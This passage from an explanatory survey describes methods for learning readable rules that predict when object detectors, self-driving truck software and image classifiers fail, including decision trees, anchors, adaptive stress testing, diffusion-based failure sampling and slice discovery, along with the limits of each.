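| T-junction: one car hides another | Time 7:30 or later, any weather except "neutral", first car closer than 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Merging: three cars join the lane, with the rising sun ahead | "Neutral" weather, time 8:00 or earlier, first car's heading at most 218.08°, third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% | 83.4% |
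| Cutting in: one car changes lane abruptly while an oncoming car crosses the centre line | Three particular models for three of the cars, and three colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

With 500 scenes, sampling error on these percentages is about three to four points, so all four increases are real. The merging rule is also plausible, because it applies to the early morning and Kim and colleagues had chosen the location so that the rising sun would cause glare. The traffic-island rule surprised them, because one would expect a detector to have more trouble with distant cars than near ones.

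The cutting-in rule comes closest to generalising from a single violation. It specifies three models, each with a probability of 1 in 14, and colour ranges with a combined probability of about 1 in 65, so about one random scene in 180,000 matches it. Among the 950 training scenes, it probably matched only the one the anchor grew from. Yet new scenes that matched it failed more than five times as often as usual. The rule did not come from that one scene alone, because the forest had also learned from the other 949.

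Such a narrow rule leaves out nearly all of the failures. Recall follows from three other quantities:

recall = precision × support / overall failure rate

The traffic-island rule requires one model out of 14, so its support is at most 7.1%. Its recall is therefore at most 0.872 × 0.071 / 0.347, or about 18%. The same calculation gives less than 1% for the merging rule and about one failure in 30,000 for the cutting-in rule. Kim and colleagues also found that recall on the test scenes was very low and sometimes zero.

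The paper reports much higher figures for the share of the original feature space that these rules cover: 69.2% for the traffic island, 95.6% for the T-junction, 89.8% for merging and 87.1% for cutting in. These figures cannot be measures of support, because a rule that requires one of 14 equally likely models cannot match 69.2% of scenes. The paper doesn't explain how they were calculated.

### Why failures were harder to learn than correct behaviour

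Kim and colleagues also learned rules for scenes in which the detector works. For the traffic island, the best one was simply an x coordinate of at least −198.1, and 89.4% of the matching test scenes passed. They scored these rules on the test scenes with F1, this time applied to the rule's predictions about whole images. Without access to the network's internals, the scores were:

| Scenario | Tree | Anchor |
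|---|---|---|
| Traffic island | 0.723 | 0.361 |
| T-junction | 0.342 | 0.457 |
| Merging | 0.631 | 0.302 |
| Cutting in | 0.622 | 0.438 |

Trees did better in three of the four scenarios, probably because a tree is built from questions that divide the whole set, while an anchor needs to be right only around one case. These scores don't apply to the failure rules, whose F1 scores Kim and colleagues left out because recall was so low.

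Failure rules are difficult to learn partly because there are few failures to learn from. At a failure rate of 10.4%, 950 cutting-in scenes contain about 99 failures. A rule for correct behaviour in that scenario has a precision of 89.6% before any conditions are added, while a failure rule starts at 10.4% and needs a much larger increase. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that predictions of rare outcomes may need very specific anchors with low coverage, and the cutting-in rule, with its six conditions, fits that description.

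Failures can also have several unrelated causes, which a single list of conditions joined by "and" cannot describe. The oracle gives the same label to an image with a missed car, a box around nothing, or two boxes around one car. *ScenicRules* (2026), which tests driving policies instead of detectors, describes a Scenic program where the car fails to yield and collides in one run, but swerves to avoid the collision and leaves the drivable area in another. *Dynasto* (2026) deals with this by grouping failed simulations according to events such as cut-ins and braking.

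Another remedy is to join several rules with "or". Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, prove that when the rules are separate paths through one decision tree, the combined rule's recall is the sum of the individual recalls, because no input can follow two paths. Their rules use neuron activations to predict whether an image contains a given feature, such as the digit 1. Combining rules raised recall on test images by 25.76% for handwritten digits and 30.81% for lymphoma tissue, and lowered precision by less than 1%. The recalls of the failing paths in a scene tree would add up in the same way, but Kim and colleagues report only the best single rule.

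*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) presents a method that learns rules for when two versions of a driving system behave differently, and limits each run to 30 rules. Accuracy was highest at about that limit, and longer lists would be hard for analysts to use.

### What the network's activations added

Kim and colleagues also ran both learners with information from inside the detector. These runs produced the failure rule for the T-junction and the rule for correct behaviour at the traffic island, both quoted earlier. The researchers recorded which neurons in one layer were active for each image, then used a decision tree to find one activation pattern typical of images the detector handled correctly and another typical of images it failed on. They split each outcome in two, according to whether the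 image produced the pattern for that outcome, and had the learners predict the four resulting labels. The rules still use only scene features, so anyone can test them without access to the detector's neurons.

This procedure produced the most precise rule for correct behaviour in every scenario. It beat the best black-box rule by 5.1 percentage points for the traffic island and by 0.7 to 1.2 points elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance with 950 test scenes. The clearest benefit was at the T-junction, where the tree's F1 score rose from 0.342 to 0.696, but the anchor's F1 score there fell from 0.457 to 0.188.

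For failures, the activations mostly made things worse. The table shows the percentage of failing images among the 500 new scenes for each rule.

| Scenario | Original program | Tree, black-box | Anchor, black-box | Tree, with activations | Anchor, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic island | 34.7 | 70.3 | 87.2 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| T-junction | 27.7 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 42.2 |
| Merging | 38.3 | 50.6 | 83.4 | 49.4 | 36.5 |
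| Cutting in | 10.4 | 37.5 | 57.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 |

Black-box anchors did best in three scenarios. At the T-junction, the tree with activations scored 3.1 points higher than the black-box tree, a difference within sampling error. In two cases, the rules that used activations produced no more failures than the original program.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between the activation patterns and failure. The patterns' support averaged about 0.65 for correct images but never exceeded 0.276 for failing ones. If support is the share of images that show a pattern, the cutting-in scenario had only about 21 failing examples of the pattern to learn from. Testing one old detector in four scenes is too little evidence to show what access to internals generally adds, but here a tester without that access would have found nearly all of the best failure rules.

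### Can these features express the true condition?

The procedure assumes that the supplied features can express the true condition for failure, but at the T-junction they apparently could not. The game sometimes put pedestrians close to the camera although the Scenic program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game did not let the researchers remove the pedestrians or record where they were, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did poorly there. Even the best T-junction rule was wrong about more than half of the new scenes.

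A rule may also use a proxy for the feature that matters. At the camera's position in the traffic-island scenario, an x coordinate of at least −198.1 means the other car is more than 11 metres away. Elsewhere on the map, the same coordinate would be unrelated to distance. Kim and colleagues fixed the camera's position and heading in every scenario, so they tested even the rules about distance at only one spot each.

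Other conditions may have no effect. At the T-junction, the best rule for correct behaviour and the best rule for failure both require a time of 7:30 or later and any weather except "neutral", so those two conditions cannot separate success from failure. A tester could check each condition by removing it and using Scenic to generate another 500 scenes. If about 87% of the traffic-island scenes still failed with any car model in place of the PRANGER, the car model would be irrelevant. Kim and colleagues report results only for complete rules, so their figures show that the rules predict failures but not which conditions cause them.

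More recent evidence suggests that an object's position deserves more attention than its type. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used image-generation software to insert objects into street photographs, then tested detectors that take a text description of what to look for. Whether the detectors missed an object depended more on the text and the scene than on the type of object. When the researchers placed the same kind of object at random points on the road, the misses clustered in certain regions of the image. A rule for such a detector would need to include the object's position in the image, which Kim and colleagues did not list among their features.

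Features can also flag most failures but flag many harmless cases with them. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) used a random forest to predict which encounters between a simulated self-driving car and another road user would lead to a failure once the testing tool varied them. The three features were the shortest time to collision, the relative distance and the relative speed. Recall was between 0.64 and 0.86 in every scenario but one, where it was 0.31, while precision was 0.12 to 0.41. Most failures looked dangerous by these measures, but so did many encounters that ended safely.

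### From the game to real roads

The 500 new scenes came from the same game as the training scenes, so they show that a rule holds for other images in that game, but not that the detector would miss a real car 8 metres away. Simulated failures can also result from inputs that would never occur in practice. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) learned readable rules for recognising such inputs in control systems and computer networks, with an average accuracy of 83%.

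For driving scenes, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) proposed using the Scenic program as a search query in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*. Their algorithm searches labelled real data for examples that match the failure scenario, and the tester runs the system on them to see whether it still fails. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) applies the idea to recordings over time and notes that an empty result is also informative, because it suggests that the data contain no examples of the scenario. The search can use only features that are labelled in the real data. A search using the cutting-in rule would need exact paint colours and the game's own car models, so it would almost certainly find nothing.

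A system may fail on a simulated image and on the matching real image for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real road images with synthetic versions of the same scenes from ten image generators. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the system's output, and mapped which parts of the image had to change. They did this for three systems, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Close agreement between a system's outputs on the real and synthetic images was at best a weak and inconsistent sign that the maps agreed. A developer who repairs a detector using simulated failures would therefore still need to test the repair on real images. A tester with only black-box access could not compare maps in this way, because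 the search for changes uses the network's gradients.

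## Simulated collisions of a commercial truck-driving system

The detector's rules described single images. A driving system makes decisions continuously, and a sensor error that is harmless for a moment can cause a collision if it lasts several seconds, so a rule for such failures has to describe a sequence.

In July 2026, researchers with funding from Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, published a method for finding rules of this kind. They applied it to a commercial trucking *stack*, the collection of programs that together drive a truck. Earlier studies had mostly tested simple academic systems, which crash far more often. The researchers simulated merges and cut-ins and added noise to the sensor data. Random noise caused no collisions, but two directed searches found noise sequences that did, and the researchers condensed these into three general sequences.

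### Why random noise finds so little

*Monte Carlo* simulation draws new random noise for every run and counts the failures. In a made-up example, a truck collides only if it perceives a neighbouring vehicle at least one standard deviation too far to the left at ten moments in a row. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance of an error this large is about 16% at each moment, and the chance of ten in a row is about one in 100 million.

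Real test problems can be almost as hard. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested a program that lands a simulated spacecraft on a pad. They needed two billion Monte Carlo runs and 520 days of computing time to estimate its failure rate, which was about one in 1.8 million.

### Searching for the likeliest collision

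The first directed method is *adaptive stress testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. At each time step, the program picks a disturbance, such as a small shift in another vehicle's perceived position. The driving system reacts, and the simulator advances to the next step. The program earns a reward for causing a collision and more reward for using likelier disturbances, so over many runs it learns to cause collisions with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

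Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why likelihood matters. A tester can nearly always force a collision, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment, but such a collision reveals little about the system. They therefore look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If x_t is the disturbance at time t and s_t the state of the simulation, the search maximises

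log p(x_1 | s_1) + log p(x_2 | s_2) + … + log p(x_T | s_T)

among the sequences that fail. For normally distributed errors, each term falls with half the square of the error, measured in standard deviations. A single error of ten standard deviations costs 50 points, while ten errors of one standard deviation cost only 5. If both push the truck equally far off course, the search will prefer the small, sustained error.

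The method requires no knowledge of the system's internals, and one version requires only control of the simulator's random number generator. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close.

The search tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided, and it tends to find the same type repeatedly. The second weakness matters more for generalisation, since a hundred copies of one failure provide no evidence about other types. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to correct both weaknesses by building knowledge about driving into the search.

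### Learning to generate varied failures

*Diffusion-based failure sampling*, which Delecki and colleagues introduced, aims for variety. Let x be a whole sequence of disturbances, p(x) its probability under the noise model, and ρ(x) the *robustness* of the resulting run, a measure of how far it stayed from failure. The method tries to draw sequences from the distribution

p*(x) ∝ p(x) if ρ(x) ≤ r_fail, and 0 otherwise,

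where r_fail is the level at which a run counts as a failure. Every kind of failure should then appear in proportion to its probability.

The sequences come from a *diffusion model*, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Training gradually covers each example with random values until nothing of it remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. It can then turn fresh random values into new examples. Since there are hardly any failures to train on at first, the method approaches them in stages:

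1. Draw random disturbance sequences, run the simulator and measure the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold that separates the runs closest to failure, usually the worst half, from the rest.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences for a requested level of robustness.
4. Request sequences between the threshold and actual failure, run them, and add the results to the data.
5. Lower the threshold to match the worst half of the new runs, retrain the model on the runs closest to failure, and repeat until the threshold reaches r_fail.

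For the spacecraft, Delecki and colleagues allowed 100,000 runs, in which Monte Carlo simulation would find 0.06 failures on average. They report that their method found more kinds of failure than adaptive stress testing and another established technique.

When Monte Carlo simulation finds failures, testers can use them to check what another method misses. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared more than 1,000 generated failures per scenario with Monte Carlo failures. The generated failures scored 0.80 on coverage, measured here as the share of Monte Carlo failures with a generated failure close by. Most of the Monte Carlo failures without a close match involved rare, abnormal steering after a collision. The truck researchers could not make this comparison because their Monte Carlo simulation found no failures. They also list the tendency of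 searches to settle on one type of failure as an unsolved problem.

### From many failing sequences to three

Both searches produce long lists of numbers. In one of Delecki and colleagues' tests, a car crosses an intersection while noise affects four measurements of another vehicle at 24 moments, so each noise sequence contains 96 numbers. Two sequences can differ in most of these numbers and still cause the same collision in the same way.

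The truck researchers looked for what the failing sequences had in common with *principal component analysis*, a standard method for describing long lists of numbers with a few. It first subtracts the average sequence x̄ from every sequence x_i. It then finds the pattern along which the sequences differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the columns of a matrix V are the first few patterns, or *components*, each sequence reduces to a few scores:

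z_i = Vᵀ(x_i − x̄)

The researchers then grouped sequences with similar scores into clusters and reversed the transformation to turn each of the three main clusters back into a noise sequence. If z_c is a point that represents a cluster, such as its centre, the general sequence is

x_c = x̄ + V z_c

The researchers call the results "eigenfailures", after the eigenvectors that define the components. When z_c is the cluster's centre, x_c is the average of the cluster's sequences, minus whatever variation the discarded components contained. Clustering has to come before averaging because different failures can cancel out. For example, Delecki and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall to the left or to the right. A push to the left and an equal push to the right average to zero, which would leave the pendulum standing.

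The components also indicate when the noise matters, since their largest weights fall at the moments when the sequences differ most. The weights can mislead if the analysis includes only failures. If every collision required an error of the same size at the same moment, that error would not vary between sequences and so would have no weight in any component. A more direct test is to remove the noise at one moment, replay the rest and see whether the truck still collides.

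Such a test is needed because a pattern that many failing sequences share may come from the search that found them. One of the general sequences, for example, contained a rightward error followed by a leftward one, but only the leftward error was necessary to cause the cut-in collision. The researchers attribute the unnecessary error to the way adaptive stress testing maximizes its reward.

### A rule without a stated condition

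The general sequences caused collisions in every scenario where the researchers replayed them, both the original ones and similar ones. Random noise had caused none, so something specific to the sequences clearly makes the stack fail. The researchers nevertheless want to train both searches on more varied scenarios, because the current results may be overfitted to the few they used.

A sequence of this kind is its own generator, since a tester can replay it in any compatible scenario with one simulation. But it includes no conditions on the scene, such as the distance or time of day that the decision trees for the object detector could specify. It is therefore unclear how close the other vehicle must be, how fast it must be moving, and which scenarios count as similar. A tester could find out by replaying the sequence at many distances and speeds and fitting a decision tree to the outcomes.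 The replays would also give the rule's precision, but measuring its recall would require an independent set of failures. The results also can't be used to estimate how often trucks would crash in service, because both methods deliberately search for collisions.

The form of the rule also limits how it can be used. Developers can replay the three sequences after every software update to check whether the weakness remains, but a truck on the road could not use them as a warning, because recognising a leftward error requires knowing the other vehicle's true position.

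*Dynasto*, which tested two neural-network controllers in a simple two-dimensional highway simulator, comes closer to stating a condition. It records another car's manoeuvres that led to a collision, then replays them from different starting positions, speeds and lanes. It discards collisions in which the other car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or hit the tested car from behind. This found 60–70% more acceptable failures than reinforcement learning alone. It then groups failures if few changes would turn one's sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking in the same lane, into the other's. This reduced about 200 failures per controller to about 12 groups. An engineer can understand "cuts in, then brakes" without replaying the collisions, although the description omits the distances and speeds that made the manoeuvre dangerous.

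### Collisions that grew out of harmless encounters

The features of an encounter may not be enough to tell whether it can end in a collision. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* examined this with InterFuser, a neural network that drives using cameras and laser sensors. The researchers restarted simulated drives that had ended safely, beginning from every second of each drive. For each restart, they made four variations by replacing the nearest vehicle with another model or changing its steering. With six-second excerpts, this exhaustive search found about 271 collisions.

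No extreme value of time to collision, distance or relative speed by itself explained which of the original encounters led to collisions. When vehicles crossed in front of the car, some failures occurred with the vehicles more than 150 metres apart, a time to collision above 1,482 seconds (nearly 25 minutes) and modest relative speeds. In left turns across traffic, failures occurred at distances of 3.29 metres or less and low relative speeds. A rule such as "less than two seconds to collision" would have missed both groups.

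These features describe the encounter before the researchers changed it. The same encounter could end safely or in a collision depending on how they changed the steering, which may partly explain why the classifiers built on these features raised so many false alarms. The truck study's sequences describe the disturbance but not the scene, and a complete rule would need to include both.

The same study also tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, but did not derive combinations of features for it. It found 30 new failures in 144 test cases. Apollo hit a stationary object in 21 of these failures, hit the side of another vehicle in four, and got stuck in five. According to the researchers, the collisions with objects typically begin when another vehicle strays into Apollo's lane. Apollo plans a sharp swerve, and its steering oscillates until it leaves the lane and hits a wall, pole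 or bench. This is a causal explanation, unlike the combinations of features for InterFuser, and developers could test it by damping the steering and repeating the 21 cases.

### When the failure belongs to the simulator

All these collisions happened in simulators, which can be inaccurate. The simulated tyres may grip too little, or the images may look unlike anything the system was trained on. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how often this might matter by testing three lane-keeping neural networks (DAVE-2, ViT and TCP) in three simulators (BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity). Each test used a road with different bends, and a run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the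 other two simulators.

Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures in one simulator, then ran some of the failing roads five times in each of the other two. They accepted a failure only if it occurred every time. On average, 47% did, so more than half of the failures were either specific to one simulator or did not recur consistently.

Searching in two simulators at once and checking the results in the third raised the average to 70%, but agreement between two simulators was not always reliable. About 99% of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey also occurred in Udacity for DAVE-2, but only 26% did for TCP. Using BeamNG and Udacity for the search raised TCP's figure to 80%. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the best pair depends on whether a network is weaker at controlling the car or at interpreting images.

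They also trained classifiers to predict from the shape of a road whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree. Random forests did best, with an AUC of 0.89 for DAVE-2, 0.81 for ViT and 0.86 for TCP. *AUC* is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen disagreement than to a randomly chosen agreement, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The data contained almost equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, partly because the researchers had searched for disagreements. If disagreements are rarer in ordinary testing, a larger share of the classifier's warnings will be false.

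Using the classifier to skip doubtful roads helped most where the simulators had been least reliable. For TCP, the share of failures that held up in Udacity rose from 26% to 44%. For ViT it hardly changed, and for DAVE-2 it fell from 98.5% to 92.9%.

On a map of roads sorted by curvature and number of bends, the predicted disagreements lay between the areas where the car failed and those where it passed, likely because a small difference between simulators is enough to change the result of a close case. This also suggests an easy check for the truck's general sequences. If a sequence still causes a collision at 80% of its original strength, the failure is less likely to depend on a small inaccuracy in the simulator.

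Repeating the truck tests in a second simulator would be much harder, because developers usually build a full driving stack for one simulator. The truck researchers did not examine how their results carry over to real roads, and they note that the sequences are only as realistic as the model of sensor noise. Lee and colleagues' method treats each disturbance as independent of the last, which makes a long error in one direction extremely improbable. But a badly aligned camera could produce the same leftward error for an entire journey. The truck's operator could look for such errors in recordings from real journeys, but outsiders would need access to those recordings.

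## Groups of misclassified images and the rules people read into them

The truck researchers could replay a sequence of sensor errors and see whether the truck still crashed. But someone testing an image classifier on ordinary photographs has only labelled images and a record of which ones the model got wrong. The photographs come without a list of scene features, and no scene program can generate more of them.

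*Slice discovery* methods look for rules in such a collection. An algorithm first finds groups of similar-looking images, called *slices*, on which the model does badly. A person or a language model then writes a rule for each slice by describing what its images have in common, for example "stop signs in snow". A developer can act on this rule by photographing more snowy roads or by delaying a launch in snowy regions. If the description is wrong, the developer may spend that effort on images the model already handles well.

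### How Domino and PlaneSpot form the groups

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Both use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to images so that similar images get similar lists. Domino works as follows:

1. Run the model under test on every image and record its prediction next to the correct label.
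2. Compute an embedding of each image with CLIP, a separate model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text.
3. Fit a *mixture model* to the embeddings, predictions and labels together. A mixture model treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points and looks for the clouds that would make the data most probable. Because the predictions and labels count too, two images tend to share a cloud if they look alike and the model also treated them alike.
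4. Rank the clouds by how far the predictions in them depart from the labels, and return the top few as slices.
5. Order the images in each slice by how well they fit its cloud, so that the most typical ones come first.

PlaneSpot takes its embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model under test and appends the model's confidence in its prediction to each one. It ranks groups of images by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which favours large groups. For example, a group of 100 images with 40 errors scores 0.4 × 40 = 16, while a group of 10 images with 9 errors scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

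Domino needs only the outputs of the model under test, so black-box access is enough. An outside auditor with labelled photographs could run it on a commercial image classifier. PlaneSpot needs the activity of a hidden layer, which black-box access does not provide. Domino instead groups images by the differences that CLIP represents, which is a possible drawback because the model under test may fail due to other differences.

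### Checking what people wrote about 60 slices

Before this study, researchers often counted a slice as a success if they could find a description that fitted most of its images. Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether the model actually tended to fail on images that fitted such descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and studied five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they gave the two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, only photographs that contained it, so every error was a failure to detect the object. Each algorithm produced four slices per object. As a baseline, the researchers made four more slices per object by drawing at random from the photographs in which the network had missed it. This gave 60 slices, 20 per condition.

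The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each described 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions. For each slice, the participant saw 20 images with the network's failures outlined in red, wrote one description that fitted as many of the images as possible, and marked the ones that matched. On average, participants judged that their description matched 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for the baseline. They also rated the algorithms' slices as easier to describe than the baseline's.

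To check a description, Johnson and colleagues needed other photographs that matched it. CLIP can also compute embeddings of text, so they used it to rank all the photographs of the object by similarity to the description. They then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing which method had produced the slice or whether the network had failed on these photographs. In this procedure, a search through existing photographs takes the place of a generator. A description counted as correct if the network did much worse on the matching photographs than on photographs of the object in general:

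accuracy on the object − accuracy on the described group > 20 percentage points

Johnson and colleagues left out the 44 descriptions for which the search found fewer than 15 matching photographs. Of the remaining 136, 70 (51%) were correct. The table gives the results by condition, along with two variations on the check.

| Condition | Images judged to match, out of 20 | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | Correct, with a search that found harder photographs |
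|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All descriptions | – | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The three conditions ranked in the same order in every version. Domino's lead over the random failures was statistically significant each time, while PlaneSpot's never was. Here Domino, the black-box method, did at least as well as PlaneSpot, which used the network's internals, although the two algorithms differ in other ways.

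The percentages are much less certain, because CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views higher. The network detected broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photographs but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". For the main check, Johnson and colleagues compared each described group with these easier photographs, since the search for the group probably favoured clear views too. A group on which the network was right 65% of the time would count as a failure group for broccoli, even though the network does better on it than on broccoli as a whole. For the last column, the search ranked photographs by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name alone. This found more matching photographs, but they were also harder. In a trial with five descriptions, the network's accuracy on matching photographs was 47% with the ordinary search and 30% with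 the new one, so the choice of search can change a rule's estimated precision by 17 percentage points.

All the photographs in the check came from the same test set as the slices, so some of the failures that had shaped a slice could count again in favour of its description. The check also measured only precision, not the share of the network's missed giraffes that the correct descriptions would cover.

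### Why a coherent group can produce a false rule

The algorithms choose images partly because the model failed on them, so a slice may not represent the whole group that its description names. The network missed 17% of all giraffes. Suppose that it also missed 17% of the giraffes standing near trees, and that the test set contained 200 such photographs. The network would have failed on 34 of them, and an algorithm that looks for groups of similar images with many errors could put 20 of those 34 into one slice. "Giraffes near trees" would describe every image in the slice, but it would be a poor rule for predicting failures, because the network would have detected the giraffe in the other 166 photographs.

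A participant who counts matching images learns how common a feature is among the displayed failures. The rule's precision depends on how common failures are among all images with that feature, which no one can work out without also seeing images the system classified correctly.

The study's results fit this explanation. Descriptions that matched more images were no more likely to be correct (the rank correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions written for Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to use coherence to measure how well these algorithms work.

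Participants also disagreed about what they saw. The three descriptions of each slice were equivalent for only 25% of the 40 slices from the two algorithms, including one of broccoli on pizza, and all different for 30%. In a pilot study, people who could write whatever they liked often joined two groups with "or", as in silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. The instructions in the main study did not allow this, because slice discovery assumes that each slice corresponds to one kind of failure. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from slices that contained several kinds of failure.

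Several participants wanted to see more of the network's results, and one asked for a way to retrieve other photographs while writing, to check the description against them. This would restore a step that Alhazen's loop performs automatically, using each new guess to produce new test cases. Johnson and colleagues suggest that such a tool look for photographs that contradict the description, since people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe.

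### Barlow's rules and the names people give them

An earlier method, Barlow, calculates both precision and recall for its rules. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 classes. Barlow passes all the images of one class, such as purses, through a second network trained to resist small malicious changes to images. People find the internal features of such networks easier to interpret. Barlow picks the 20 features most informative about whether the first network failed, then fits a decision tree with at most three levels of questions. Each path through the tree is a rule, as with the object detector's scenes.

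Singla and colleagues call a rule's precision its error rate and its recall its error coverage. They rank rules by the product of the two. For a given set of images, this produces the same order as PlaneSpot's score. The features come from the second network, so a tester needs only black-box access to the first.

The table shows some of the rules, with Singla and colleagues' names for the features. Each rule is that the named feature is weak or absent.

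| Images | Weak or absent feature | Error rate, all images | Error rate, matching images | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purses | Buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Monasteries | Greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35.4% |
| Tiger cats | Close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
| Hogs | Pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Baseballs | Stitch pattern | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% |
| Images classified as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog | Dog collar | 20.9% | 31.8% | 45.6% |

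From the figures for purses, we can work out that the rule matches about 47% of the images and that the network fails on about 21% of the rest. The error rate is therefore twice as high when the buckle feature is weak. But the network still classifies most of the matching purses correctly, so the rule would be a poor way to predict failures on individual photographs. Singla and colleagues intended the rules to guide engineers, who might, for example, add photographs of ridgebacks without collars to the training data.

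All six rules use a single feature. When Singla and colleagues let the trees combine up to three features, the share of classes with a useful rule rose from 59.6% to 90.0%. They counted a rule as useful if the images it matched had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average and included more than 20% of the errors. However, they learned and scored the rules on the same images, and a deeper tree has more opportunities to fit chance patterns. The network had also trained on these images, so its failures on new photographs may follow other patterns.

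The rule for purses is actually "feature 1456 is below 0.3641", and the 41.8% applies to that condition. "No buckle" is an interpretation, which Singla and colleagues reached by looking at the images in which the feature was strongest, heat maps of the regions it responded to, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate it. They then looked at randomly chosen failures that matched the rule and saw no buckles. As with the giraffes near trees, these failures don't show how often the network succeeds on purses without buckles.

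Such names can also vary from person to person. Singla and colleagues asked 312 crowd workers to describe features, with five people for almost every feature. One feature from images classified as scuba divers, which they list as easy to describe, was described as "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". In a separate study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined the rules for two classes, and four could not describe the features for one of the two. A developer who wants to be sure of the rule can keep the numerical condition and run the second network on new images, but a regulator could hardly write that condition into a requirement.

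### Letting a machine choose the words

Automatic descriptions would remove the differences between readers. Johnson and colleagues chose human writers partly because earlier research had found that machine-learning models often produced nonsensical descriptions. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, avoided this problem by having their system choose from a prepared list of sentences. They call the task *language-based error explanation*. The system works in five steps:

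1. Split the images into hard and easy ones according to how confident the model is about each.
2. Group the hard images and the easy images separately by their embeddings, which come from an open version of CLIP.
3. Measure how close each sentence on the list is to the centre of each group.
4. Compare every hard group with the most similar easy group, and keep three sentences that fit the hard group but not the easy one.
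5. Combine the sentences from all the hard groups.

The system needs only the model's outputs and, unlike Domino, can form its groups without correct labels. Csurka and colleagues compared the quality of the groups on image collections in which certain objects nearly always appeared against certain backgrounds, which gives any model trained on them a known weakness. When they formed and tested groups on images with every combination of object and background equally common, 54–55% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching group showed the right combination. The figures were 44–53% for Domino and 59–69% for FACTS, a more complex method.

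Their check on the sentences includes successes that a slice may leave out. A sentence counts as a failure description if the model's average performance on all images matching it, inside or outside the hard group, is at least 0.2 standard deviations below its overall average. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, this would be a margin of 8 percentage points, which is looser than the 20 points that Johnson and colleagues used.

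Under this check, Csurka and colleagues also found sentences that described a group well but did not describe a failure. They tested a model that labels every part of a street scene, trained on European cities in clear daylight. On scenes from India, the sentences chosen only for how well they fitted each hard group included "with people on the road" and "with vehicle on the road", but the model did no worse than usual on images matching either one. Comparing hard groups with easy ones helped there, but it could also remove the right answer. On a collection of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the model did worse at night, but the methods that compared groups failed to identify this because the nearest easy groups also contained night scenes.

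On that same collection, all the methods chose a sentence about fog, which fitted the images but did not count as a failure description. In two other collections, fog did count as one. The results probably differ because failure is judged against the model's average performance on each collection. Where every image shows bad weather or darkness, that average is already low, and the model may do no worse in fog. A rule that a developer learns from one collection may therefore be wrong about another, even if the model hasn't changed.

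The list of sentences also limits the system, which can report only causes that appear on the list. Csurka and colleagues wrote 148 sentences by hand for the street scenes. They also had a language model generate 1,016, but some were of little use, such as one about "pajama weather".

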